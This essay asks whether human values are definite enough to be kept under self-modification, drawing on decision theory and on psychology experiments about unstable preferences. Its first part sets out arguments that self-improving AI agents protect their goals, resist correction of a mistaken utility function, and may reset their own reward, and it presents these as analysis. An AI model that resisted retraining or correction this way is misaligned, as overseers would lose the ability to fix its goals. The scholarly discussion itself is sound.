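# Are human values definite enough to be preserved under self-modification?

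## The question, and the simple case of a mind with a fixed objective

A mind modifies itself when it deliberately changes the machinery that produces its thoughts, motives or choices. People already do this in modest ways, with drugs and electrical brain stimulation, and may one day do it far more thoroughly. One worry is that the changed person will stop caring about the things they used to care about. That worry raises the question of whether human values are definite enough now, before any modification, for there to be a fact about whether they survive it.

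Suppose a doctor offers a composer a treatment that will permanently sharpen her memory and concentration. It also leaves patients caring slightly more about finishing what they start and slightly less about company. She wants the sharper mind but does not want to end up caring about the wrong things. What should she check? She could ask former patients whether they are glad they had the treatment, but they would answer with the motives it gave them. She could list what she cares about before and after the treatment, but her list would change on a bad day even without it, and she has never had to say how many finished bars of music an evening with her brother is worth.

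Values here are what a person cares about for its own sake, as distinct from passing urges and means to other ends. The composer's affection for her brother is a value, but her craving for a cigarette and her wish to renew her passport are not. Value drift is a gradual change in values that nobody chose as such.

Her treatment is somewhere in the middle of a wide range of interventions. Stimulants, antidepressants and implanted electrodes, which doctors already use, are at the near end. Uploading, which would mean copying the structure of a brain into a computer and running the copy, is at the far end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) allowed that an upload might inherit the motivations of its human original, and might keep some of them even after enhancement to superhuman intelligence. He also warned that the copying, or the later running and enhancement, could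 easily corrupt them. But we can call a copy's motivations corrupt only if we can compare them with the original's.

One idealized kind of mind does have such an original. Decision theorists describe an agent by its utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, to which we can add numbers. Suppose ending up dry with free hands is worth 10, dry but carrying an umbrella 7, and wet 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 40%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and taking it has 7, so the agent takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 20%, leaving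 it has an expected utility of 8, so the agent leaves it. The agent's choice changed with the forecast, but its utility function stayed the same.

An agent has a fixed objective when it stores its utility function separately from its beliefs and skills, and the function stays the same as they improve. Such an agent could answer the composer's question by reading its utility function before and after the treatment and checking whether both versions rank everything the same way.

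### Why an agent would keep its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity. The argument has five premises when spelled out.

1. The agent has final goals, meaning things it pursues for their own sake, and these concern the future as well as the present moment.
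2. How far the goals are met depends partly on what the agent itself does later.
3. At any later time the agent will act on whatever goals it has then.
4. The agent can foresee this.
5. The agent chooses among its present options, including options to change itself, by its present goals.

A successor with different goals would generally do less for the agent's present ones, so the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. This reason is purely instrumental, so it applies even if the agent feels no attachment to its goals. It covers only final goals, since an agent will replace its subgoals as it learns, as the umbrella case shows. Bostrom thinks this reason is in one sense more basic than the reason to survive, because software that can copy itself and switch bodies has little reason to protect any particular copy. For such a being, survival might consist largely of keeping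 the same goals.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot's utility function counts the chess games it wins, and somebody proposes changing the function to count checkers wins too. Suppose the robot will play 1,000 games a year for ten years and wins 60% of its chess games. An upgrade to its search algorithm would raise that to 80% and let it win 90% of its checkers games. The robot can refuse the upgrade, accept it and keep its current utility function, or accept it together with a new function that counts a win at either game as one point.

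| Option | What happens in ten years | Score by the present function | Score by the successor's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 chess wins | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Upgrade, same function | 8,000 chess wins | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Upgrade, checkers counts too | 9,000 checkers wins | 0 | 9,000 |

With the new function, the robot would play only checkers, because wins come more easily there. That successor would do better by its own function than any other version of the robot. But the present robot chooses by its current function, which counts chess wins, so the third option is worth nothing to it. It therefore takes the upgrade and leaves the function alone.

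A small edit to the function completely changed the behaviour. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, states as a general rule that any change in the utility function will lead to a complete change in future behaviour. That is too strong. The switch was total here because every win counts for as much as the last. If each further win at one game counted for a little less, the successor would divide its time between games, and the loss, measured by the present function, would be partial. How much a slight change in values matters depends on the shape of the function, which a person weighing a "slight" side effect would need to know.

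The argument gives the robot a reason to keep its objective, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose the robot's owner will scrap it after one more year, in which it would win 600 chess games, unless it accepts a new function that would have it devote only half its games to chess. Even without the upgrade, it would then win 300 chess games a year, or 3,000 over the decade, so it should accept. Omohundro lists similar cases: a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system that prefers altered goals to destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to rehabilitation to stay out of prison.

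Premise 5 has drawn a more basic objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has. The agent fails at the goal only after the change, when it no longer has that goal. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose the intention overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she guarantees that the wall will not be blue, and she makes that decision while she still has the goal.

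Another commenter gave a numerical example in which two actions each produce ten paperclips at the next step, but one also replaces the agent's interest in paperclips with an interest in cakes. An agent that scores only the next step is indifferent between them, while one that scores the paperclips it will make over its whole lifespan strongly prefers the action that leaves its interest in paperclips intact. The chess robot is built to be the second kind of agent, so the critics are right about it. But Southan and colleagues have a point about goals in general, since having a goal does not by itself commit anyone to scoring the whole future by it. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday, and it is hard to see that she has lost anything. Many human wants are like Ronya's and matter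 only while one has them. The composer's concern for her brother is different, since she wants him to be well whether or not she goes on wanting it.

### Three ways of scoring a changed future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the goal-preservation argument and found the conditions under which it works. At each time step in their model, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which utility function it will have from the next step on, then receives an observation. In a variant, it instead chooses its next policy, the complete rule by which it picks actions from its history. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and that value is multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a perfect future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

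An agent in this model needs a way to score a future in which it may have changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but predicts its own later actions as if it would go on choosing by its present policy, whatever it does to itself now.
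- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function and predicts its later actions from the policy it will then really have.

Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and whose utility is the reward it receives for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command that resets its utility function to always return 1. Suppose that the program receives an average reward of 0.5 a step if it plays honestly, which makes the future worth 5. Suppose also that after a reset it would move at random and receive an average of 0.05 a step, which makes the future worth 0.5.

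The hedonistic program scores the reset at 10, because its later self will rate every moment as perfect, so it enters the command. The ignorant program scores both the reset and leaving things alone at 5, because it predicts that it will go on playing well either way. It is therefore indifferent between them and may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic program scores the reset at 0.5, because it predicts that its successor will play badly and scores that successor by the reward for winning. It therefore leaves its function as it is.

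The theorem for realistic agents is more general than the example. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally by its original utility function can always keep its present policy. Any replacement policy that would choose worse after even one possible observation has a lower expected score, because the model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the agent will not pick it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may rewrite itself as often as it likes, for instance to run faster, and every later version will still act optimally by the original utility function.

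Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because a realistic agent is defined as one that maximizes what its first function measures. The two failures are more informative. They show that an intelligent agent with a goal will not necessarily keep that goal safe. It must also foresee how a change will affect its later choices and judge the result by its current standard.

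This is why the composer's first idea was flawed. Asking former patients whether they are glad scores the future the way the hedonistic program does, so a treatment that left people content with anything at all would pass perfectly. Her alternative is the realistic method, in which she foresees how she would live after the treatment and judges that life by her present values. This method works only if her present values give an answer.

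The realistic method also has drawbacks. If the first function is wrong, the agent will resist anyone who tries to correct it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent has an incentive to make itself stop learning. A fifteen-year-old with realistic scoring and full control of their own brain might well fix their values permanently, and few adults would want to still have the values they had at fifteen.

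The theorem assumes an agent that never chooses badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption in several ways. When an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε, its loss after t steps of possible self-modification can grow to ε/γ^(t−1), until it has lost everything it could lose. This happens because discounting gives little weight to distant harm, so a choice that leads to a large loss much later can still be within ε of the best when the agent makes it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss reaches the full value of 10 by the sixty-seventh step. Errors of knowledge do much less harm. An agent that chooses perfectly by a slightly wrong utility function, with the same ε, loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 and does not grow with time. These are worst cases,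 and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly.

However, even if the agent drifts completely away from its original objective, that objective remains definite. The original function still assigns a number to whatever the agent now does, so we can say at every step how far its behaviour has moved.

### The exceptions, and the parent

Bostrom names four situations in which an agent with fixed final goals may still change them on purpose. The first is signalling. If others can inspect the agent's goals, it may gain by really adopting the goal of honouring its commitments, because partners will then make deals they would otherwise refuse. Second, others may have preferences about the agent's goals, which the agent has reason to satisfy or frustrate. Third, the agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Fourth,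 if part of its utility function takes a lot of memory to store and will almost never make a difference, the agent may delete that part.

Omohundro's list in the talk overlaps with this one. It includes the resources needed to store a utility function, and a version of signalling in which an agent might add a taste for retribution to its function and reveal it to others as a deterrent. He also describes an odder case, an agent whose utility is the length of time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. Like the case of the robot facing the scrapyard, all of these follow from the argument for goal preservation, because the change scores higher on the agent's present function than no change would.

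Humans fit this simple case less neatly. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals and values drift, and suggests that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. On that account, much of what looks like a change in values is a discovery of what they already were. The composer who gives up teaching may have learned that she never cared about it for its own sake. But Bostrom grants that people also knowingly and willingly change the values themselves. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they feel little for this future child when they decide and may not even like children.

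A chess robot in the parent's position would refuse to change its goals unless the change was worthwhile by its present objective function. Bostrom suggests two ways the parent could be just as reasonable as the robot. The parent may already place final value on becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or the parent may value certain experiences and a certain social role, and getting them requires the change in goals. He adds that human goals can be inconsistent, and that some people may want to change a few of theirs for that reason.

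Both readings defend the parent by appealing to a present value that supports the change, but it is not obvious that such a value always exists. Many new parents, if asked which reading was true of them before the birth, will not know, and some will give whichever answer the question suggests. Perhaps one reading was true and the parents could not tell which, or perhaps nothing in their heads at the time was definite enough to make one true and the other false. This doubt cannot arise with the robot, because anyone can open it up and inspect its objective.

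### Wanting to keep one's values, and having something to keep

Cases like this raise two questions that are easily confused. One is whether people want to keep their values, and how much they would give up to keep them. The other is whether "keeping" them is well defined, so that a given change either preserves them or does not.

Answering one question does not settle the other. The ignorant chess program has no preference between keeping its objective and losing it, but there is a fact about whether it has lost it. The composer may care more about staying true to her values than about anything else the treatment could bring, yet it may be indeterminate whether she has done so. Indeterminate here means that no fact settles the answer, not that the answer is unknown. The parent's willingness to change is evidence on the first question. It shows that people accept some changes in what they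 value, but not that their values were vague to begin with.

The argument for goal preservation needs the same care. It gives an agent a reason to keep its final goals, but it depends on the agent having final goals that can be kept. If human beings lack such goals, that limits how far the argument applies to them but does not refute it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, compare how people and artificial minds would revise themselves. They start from the point that any mind, human or artificial, has to use the preferences it already has when it reconsiders them. Evolution shaped human beings to spread their genes, but people who reflect on their lives do not decide to spend them in sperm and egg donor clinics. They judge by what they now find good, which is having a few children whom they love. An artificial mind that wanted to bake cheesecakes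 300 metres tall would reflect in the same way. It would see that wanting such cheesecakes leads to their being baked, and so would find no reason to change what it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the human case is less tidy because people do not keep ends and means apart. In standard decision theory, learning that the shop has run out of orange juice changes the expected utility of going there, but not the utility of orange juice. But a person who has driven to the same shop a hundred times may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away. People have also permanently revised their principles after reading stories, and some who were indifferent to slavery came to believe within their lifetimes that it mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares note that decision theory can accommodate uncertainty about one's own utilities, and even utilities for having certain utilities, but they think that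 what happens in people is notably more complicated than either.

They expect real artificial minds to have tangled goals too, though tangled in different ways from ours. The agent with a fixed objective is best taken as a standard of comparison, because "the same values" has an exact meaning for it. That meaning depends on three assumptions, all of which humans appear to violate.

One assumption is that values are separate from the rest of the mind. An engineer can replace the robot's search algorithm without changing the function that counts wins. The composer's treatment changes a brain that, as far as anyone can tell, has no separate part for what she cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that curiosity does roughly the job of calculating which information is worth having. A mind that didn't value its own curiosity might remove the impulse once it could do the calculation directly,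 and by its own standards lose nothing. But people value curiosity for its own sake as well as for what it helps them learn. If the treatment made the composer less curious and better informed, she would have to decide whether her curiosity had been a value or a tool before she could judge whether her values had been preserved, and it may have been both in no fixed proportion.

A utility function also requires a consistent ranking. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* presents the theorem that a rational agent's value for an outcome can be measured by a single real number, and calls it surprising because preferences seem too many-sided for that. The theorem holds only for agents whose preferences are consistent. Omohundro gives the usual example of inconsistent preferences, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No assignment of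 numbers fits all three preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than itself. Experiments find inconsistencies in real people's choices too, though how deep they go is a separate question.

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such flaws, because a traveller with these preferences drives in circles and gains nothing, and because others can exploit the flaw for money. If that is right, a person with enough control over their own mind would be under pressure to become an agent with a utility function. Bostrom is more doubtful about the parallel case of incoherent beliefs, since someone who never meets a clever bookmaker, or who has a policy of not betting, may lose very little by having them. A traveller who is determined to be consistent must still choose which of the three preferences to give up. Giving up any one of them breaks the circle, but dropping the preference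 for Chicago over Memphis puts Memphis first, dropping Memphis over New York puts New York first, and dropping New York over Chicago puts Chicago first. Each repair keeps two of the three original preferences, and the circle itself gives no reason to count one repair, rather than another, as preserving the traveller's values.

The remaining assumption is that the concepts used to state the ranking do not change. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goals into the new picture, a problem that can become what the literature calls an ontological crisis. The chess robot is fairly safe from this, since it is unlikely to learn that there is no such thing as winning at chess. Human values rely on concepts that new facts can more easily undermine. Suppose the composer wants to finish her symphony herself, and later chooses uploading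 over the treatment. If two copies of her wake up in the computer, both remember starting the work, and only one of them finishes it, her value does not determine whether she got what she wanted.

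## How consistent and stable human values are when measured

The composer can judge a changed future by her present values only where those values determine an answer. Psychologists have tested how often people's values do this, usually with smaller stakes than hers, by asking for the same judgment in two different ways or on two different days and comparing the replies. An agent with a utility function would give matching replies every time, because the number it assigns to an outcome does not depend on how anyone asks.

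### Choosing and pricing

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People can show which bet they value more by choosing one to play, or by naming the lowest price at which they would sell each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that the two methods would give different rankings. They asked 173 students to choose between a safer and a riskier bet in several pairs like this one and then, after about an hour of other work, to price every bet separately. Of these students, 73% put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite pattern was rare, and 83% of the students never chose the riskier bet and then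 priced the safer one higher.

Indifference does not explain this. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high for choices they later contradicted. Random slips do not explain it either. Suppose each student has one true preference in each pair, which favours the safer bet with probability p, and reports it wrongly with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. A student will then choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher with probability

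p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

where the first term covers slips in pricing and the second covers slips in choosing. The other three combinations of answers have similar formulas, and together they let us work out p(1 − p) from how often each combination occurred. That product can never be more than 0.25. The data from Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, which no p can produce. Even at p = 0.5, where the product is largest, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the slip rates. Among the 173 students, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

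Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that pricing a bet and choosing between bets direct attention to different things. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a large prize. Choosing has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, of the two amounts at stake, only the possible loss affected people's choices and only the possible win affected their prices.

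Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found the same effect in gamblers playing with their own money, not just in students playing for imaginary money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a professional dealer ran similar bets for 44 players in a Las Vegas casino. After choosing the safer of two favourable bets, players priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. After choosing the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 10% of the time. Players might have asked high prices for every bet, either to get a better deal or because they would rather play than sell. To test whether this explained the results, Lichtenstein and Slovic included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. Players who had chosen the bet with the larger possible loss would still usually pay more to be rid of it than to be rid of the other.

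The experimenters also interviewed 11 people who had shown the reversal, to see whether they would change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three did so only after a demonstration that their answers could cost them money, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of one interview, with a student who had chosen the safer bet three times out of three but whose final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. He would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and then sell that for 401. He would have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He understood at once, but he thought it would be wrong to cut his price for the riskier bet to 399, something he would do "just to make myself look rational". He also knew that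 he would not be happier playing the riskier bet.

Like the traveller circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, he could restore consistency in more than one way, and neither felt to him like correcting a mistake. A drug that lowered his price to 399 would have made him more consistent, but it is hard to say whether he would have kept his values.

However, his choices by themselves were perfectly steady, which seems fairly typical. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had people choose repeatedly between bets and various certain sums. Because people's answers to such questions can vary, the study estimated what a bet was worth to someone as the sum they preferred to it about half the time. These estimates mostly agreed with people's direct choices between the bets, and the few reversals were small. When the same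 people named prices directly, the usual reversals came back strongly. People were consistent within each method, but the two methods ranked the bets differently. This could be because choices express a real preference that pricing distorts, or because people have two habits of response with no further preference behind them.

### Orderly prices from arbitrary starting points

Results like these led many psychologists to think that people often construct their preferences when asked, partly from features of the question, instead of recalling them from memory. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to show how much of a preference people can construct this way. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two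 digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might determine whether they actually bought one of the products.

The digits are close to random, so they should not have affected the offers. Yet students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Their relative prices stayed sensible, with more than 95% of the students pricing the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

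Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a better one. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, their preferences don't determine whether they would pay it for either wine. If they happen to say yes for the ordinary wine, they must then value the better wine at more than $25 to stay consistent. Someone who remembered and respected all their earlier answers would never contradict themselves, even though the first answer was arbitrary. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that a person had a definite value before the first choice. People who modify themselves to be more consistent may make arbitrary answers like this one permanent.

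The students may not have known what keyboards cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant high-pitched tone, which has no market price and which people could hear before they priced it. They asked some of 132 students and other volunteers whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then demanded 40 cents on average to hear the tone again, and the second group 60. Both groups asked for more money for longer tones, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds, by which time they knew the tone very well. When 53 students bid in an auction version, bids within each group moved towards a shared price, but that price still differed between groups that had been asked different starting questions.

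The order of the questions mattered too. Ninety students priced tones lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, half from shortest to longest and half in the reverse order. On average, students asked for $5.16 for the longest tone when they priced it first and $7.15 when they priced it last. For the shortest tone, the averages were $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. This is path dependence, in which the result of a process depends on the order or accidents of the steps leading to it.

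The students also ranked the tone against everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or having a blood test, but their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked it. The arbitrary digits seem to have changed how the students converted annoyance into money without changing how annoying they found the tone.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found that arbitrary numbers only weakly affected how people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. The threefold gap for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much such numbers usually change the prices people give. The claim that some people's prices are not fixed is better supported, because people's choices between options can also disagree with the prices they put on them.

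Sometimes even whether people see an experience as good or bad seems to depend on what they are asked about it. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) told 146 students that their professor would be reading poetry by Walt Whitman. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those first asked about paying, 35% wanted to come, compared with 8% of those first asked about being paid. The students may have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading, so in another experiment the professor read aloud for a minute first, and each student could see that the last digit of their own social security number decided which question they got. The difference remained, at 49% against 9%.

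That last experiment had only 81 participants, and Ariely and colleagues chose poetry because it is an ambiguous pleasure. They accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. They suspect, but did not test, that marriages, careers and holidays are more like the poetry reading than like a toothache, because each mixes many good and bad moments. These results don't suggest that an odd question could turn the composer against her brother, but it might well change how many finished bars of music she says an evening with him is worth.

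### Values that move while people choose

People also give different answers to the same question, sometimes within an hour. In a laboratory study, 30 people said what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, on a scale from $0 to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Sixty of the pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. If each choice came from a fixed value plus fresh random noise, the time between the two choices would not have mattered.

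A simple model with changing values fitted people's snack choices better than one with fixed values. It raises a snack's value by a set amount each time the person chooses it and lowers it by the same amount each time the person rejects it. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. The model also fitted better when researchers ran it through the choices in their true order than in reverse, which would not happen if the values had stayed the same. However, a ten-minute craving for something salty would affect several choices in a row and produce much the same pattern, so the model does not prove that choosing a snack makes people like it more.

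Psychologists have long reported a related effect, choice-induced preference change: after a choice, people rate the option they chose higher than before and the option they rejected lower. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, describe a statistical problem that Chen and Risen pointed out in the standard experiment in 2010. Suppose someone's real liking for nuts is 60 out of 100 and for crisps 50, but they carelessly rate both at 55. They choose the nuts, which they do like more, and then rate both again more carefully, at 60 and 50. The ratings have moved ten points apart, although the person's tastes have not changed.

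Lee and Holyoak had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose between them in pairs, and rate them again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks while choosing. At that point, the gap between chosen and rejected snacks had widened by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale in one group and 6.5 in the other. By the final ratings, the gap was only about 2 points wider than at the start in all three groups, so half to two thirds of the change in those two groups had faded. Lee and Holyoak simulated the statistical artifact and found that it could not explain their results. People also chose faster and more confidently when their ratings had spread further apart. People seem to exaggerate the difference between two options while deciding, and some of the exaggeration remains afterwards.

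These changes are small, so they will mostly affect choices between options that are nearly tied. For the composer, accepting the treatment and refusing it may be nearly tied. If so, thinking hard about whether to accept it will slightly alter the preferences she uses to judge it.

### One scale or several

In most of these experiments, people have to place very different things on a single scale of money or liking. Perhaps they struggle because they have no such scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people can compare options only by some particular standard, which they call a covering value, and that there is no higher standard for weighing covering values against each other. In one of their examples, a university department has two candidates for a job. The first has an h-index of 62, which measures how often other researchers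 cite a person's work, and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If the department cares about both research and teaching, then on this view no higher standard determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

A reversal therefore need not involve a mistake. Someone who chooses chips over sorbet when hungry and sorbet over chips when thirsty has not changed their mind about either food. Walasek and Brown think that many laboratory reversals happen because the experiment doesn't make clear which covering value people should use to compare the options.

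They add that without a common scale, someone with several covering values must either decide by one alone or count how many favour each option. Counting can produce circles even when every covering value gives a definite ranking. Suppose the traveller ranks the cities by climate as Memphis, New York, Chicago, by cost as New York, Chicago, Memphis, and by friends nearby as Chicago, Memphis, New York. Memphis then beats New York on climate and friends, New York beats Chicago on climate and cost, and Chicago beats Memphis on cost and friends, which forms the circle that no utility function can represent. Walasek and Brown connect such cases to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

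Walasek and Brown offer an argument rather than an experiment for their claim that people have no common scale of value, and they admit that it is difficult to prove that something does not exist. They suggest telling people who are choosing between smartphones that battery life matters most, and they expect the usual inconsistencies to disappear. But that instruction would make almost anyone consistent, including someone who has a single scale and is unsure how to apply it. Brain scans also pose a difficulty, because activity in the same few regions tracks how much people value money, food and attractive faces. Many researchers take this as evidence for a common scale, though Walasek and Brown think they can explain it without one. Their account also excludes gambles, so it does not directly cover the reversals between choosing and pricing.

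If they are right, there is no correct balance between how much the composer cares about her music and how much she cares about her brother. She can ask whether the treatment would leave her caring about both, but not whether it would preserve the correct balance, even though a small shift in that balance is the side effect she is worried about.

### Values over days and decades

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Such decisions are closer to what most people mean by their values than preferences about snacks or keyboards are. Each patient was described by eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks,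 with 60 comparisons per session. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were far from answering at random, since with so few repetitions someone flipping a coin would do so a little over a third of the time. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. They also changed their answers more often if they took more of the features into account. These results roughly fit the idea that people's moral values are definite about lopsided cases and become vague as the considerations balance out, but they would also fit if people's values are always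 definite and close cases are easier to get wrong.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by fitting a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature, so a change in the model between sessions might reflect a change in the person's reasoning. Some people relied more and more on the one or two features that mattered most to them, which could mean that practice had clarified their views or that they were tired and taking shortcuts. The largest group, 153 people, often changed both their answers and the weights they gave to the features. They might have been rethinking the problem, treating each case separately or not paying much attention. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from choices alone, even choices collected repeatedly, because the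 data don't record why anyone changed. The study also covered only a period of days, and few people would expect their moral outlook to change much in that time.

To study values over longer periods, researchers have mostly used questionnaires about broad priorities. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement, self-direction and benevolence, which is concern for the people close to oneself. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that they largely kept their places relative to one another, so someone who cared more about tradition than most at the start usually still did at the end. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) found considerable stability over eight years even in people who were about 20 at the start, although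 the average importance of some values shifted.

These results are compatible with the unstable choices. Suppose someone who values security has a 70% chance of taking the cautious option whenever caution means giving something up, independently on each occasion. If we give this person the same choice twice, the two answers will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But if we record 100 such choices, the share of cautious ones will nearly always be between 60% and 80%, and another 100 next year will give a similar share. A questionnaire that asks several questions about each value averages out noise in a similar way.

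Broad priorities also leave most particular choices open. The composer may always put benevolence above achievement and still have no settled view on whether to skip dinner with her brother to finish a movement. A questionnaire measures how people describe themselves, so a treatment could change how she spends her evenings without changing any of her scores. High stability in these studies means that people keep their places relative to others, which can happen even if everyone's values drift in the same direction.

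People do not expect to change much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged between 18 and 68. They asked some how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they would change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

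A gap between prediction and memory could mean that people underestimate future change or that they exaggerate past change. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared people's memories with a survey that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and the real change was close to what people remembered. They had no such check for values. If the illusion extends to values, the composer will tend to blame the treatment for changes that would have happened anyway, because she expects that she would stay the same without it.

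### When medicine changes what people want

In the choice experiments, nobody can see what caused an answer to change. In medical treatment, doctors can sometimes identify the cause of a change by turning off a stimulator or lowering a dose and seeing whether the change goes away.

*A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 59-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to stimulate a part of his brain involved in reward. He had never been a great music lover, though he liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch songs. About six months after the stimulation began, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought Cash's recordings and soon listened to nothing else. Whenever the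 batteries in his stimulators ran down, he lost interest in Cash and went back to his old favourites.

The man had one fairly definite taste with the current on and another with it off. Random noise would not change with the battery in this way, so there was something for the stimulation to change. But this is a report of one patient, who knew about his treatment, and it concerns a taste in music rather than, say, his love for his family. It also does not show whether the current gave him a new taste or let him enjoy something he would always have liked if he had been able to respond to it.

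Drugs can also change many people's behaviour. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester et al., 2010) reports that 13.6% of 3,090 patients had at least one of four problems: gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour or binge eating. The rate was 17.1% among those taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% among those who were not. A survey at a single point in time cannot prove that the drugs caused the difference, but doctors have also seen such behaviour begin after patients start an agonist and fade after they stop.

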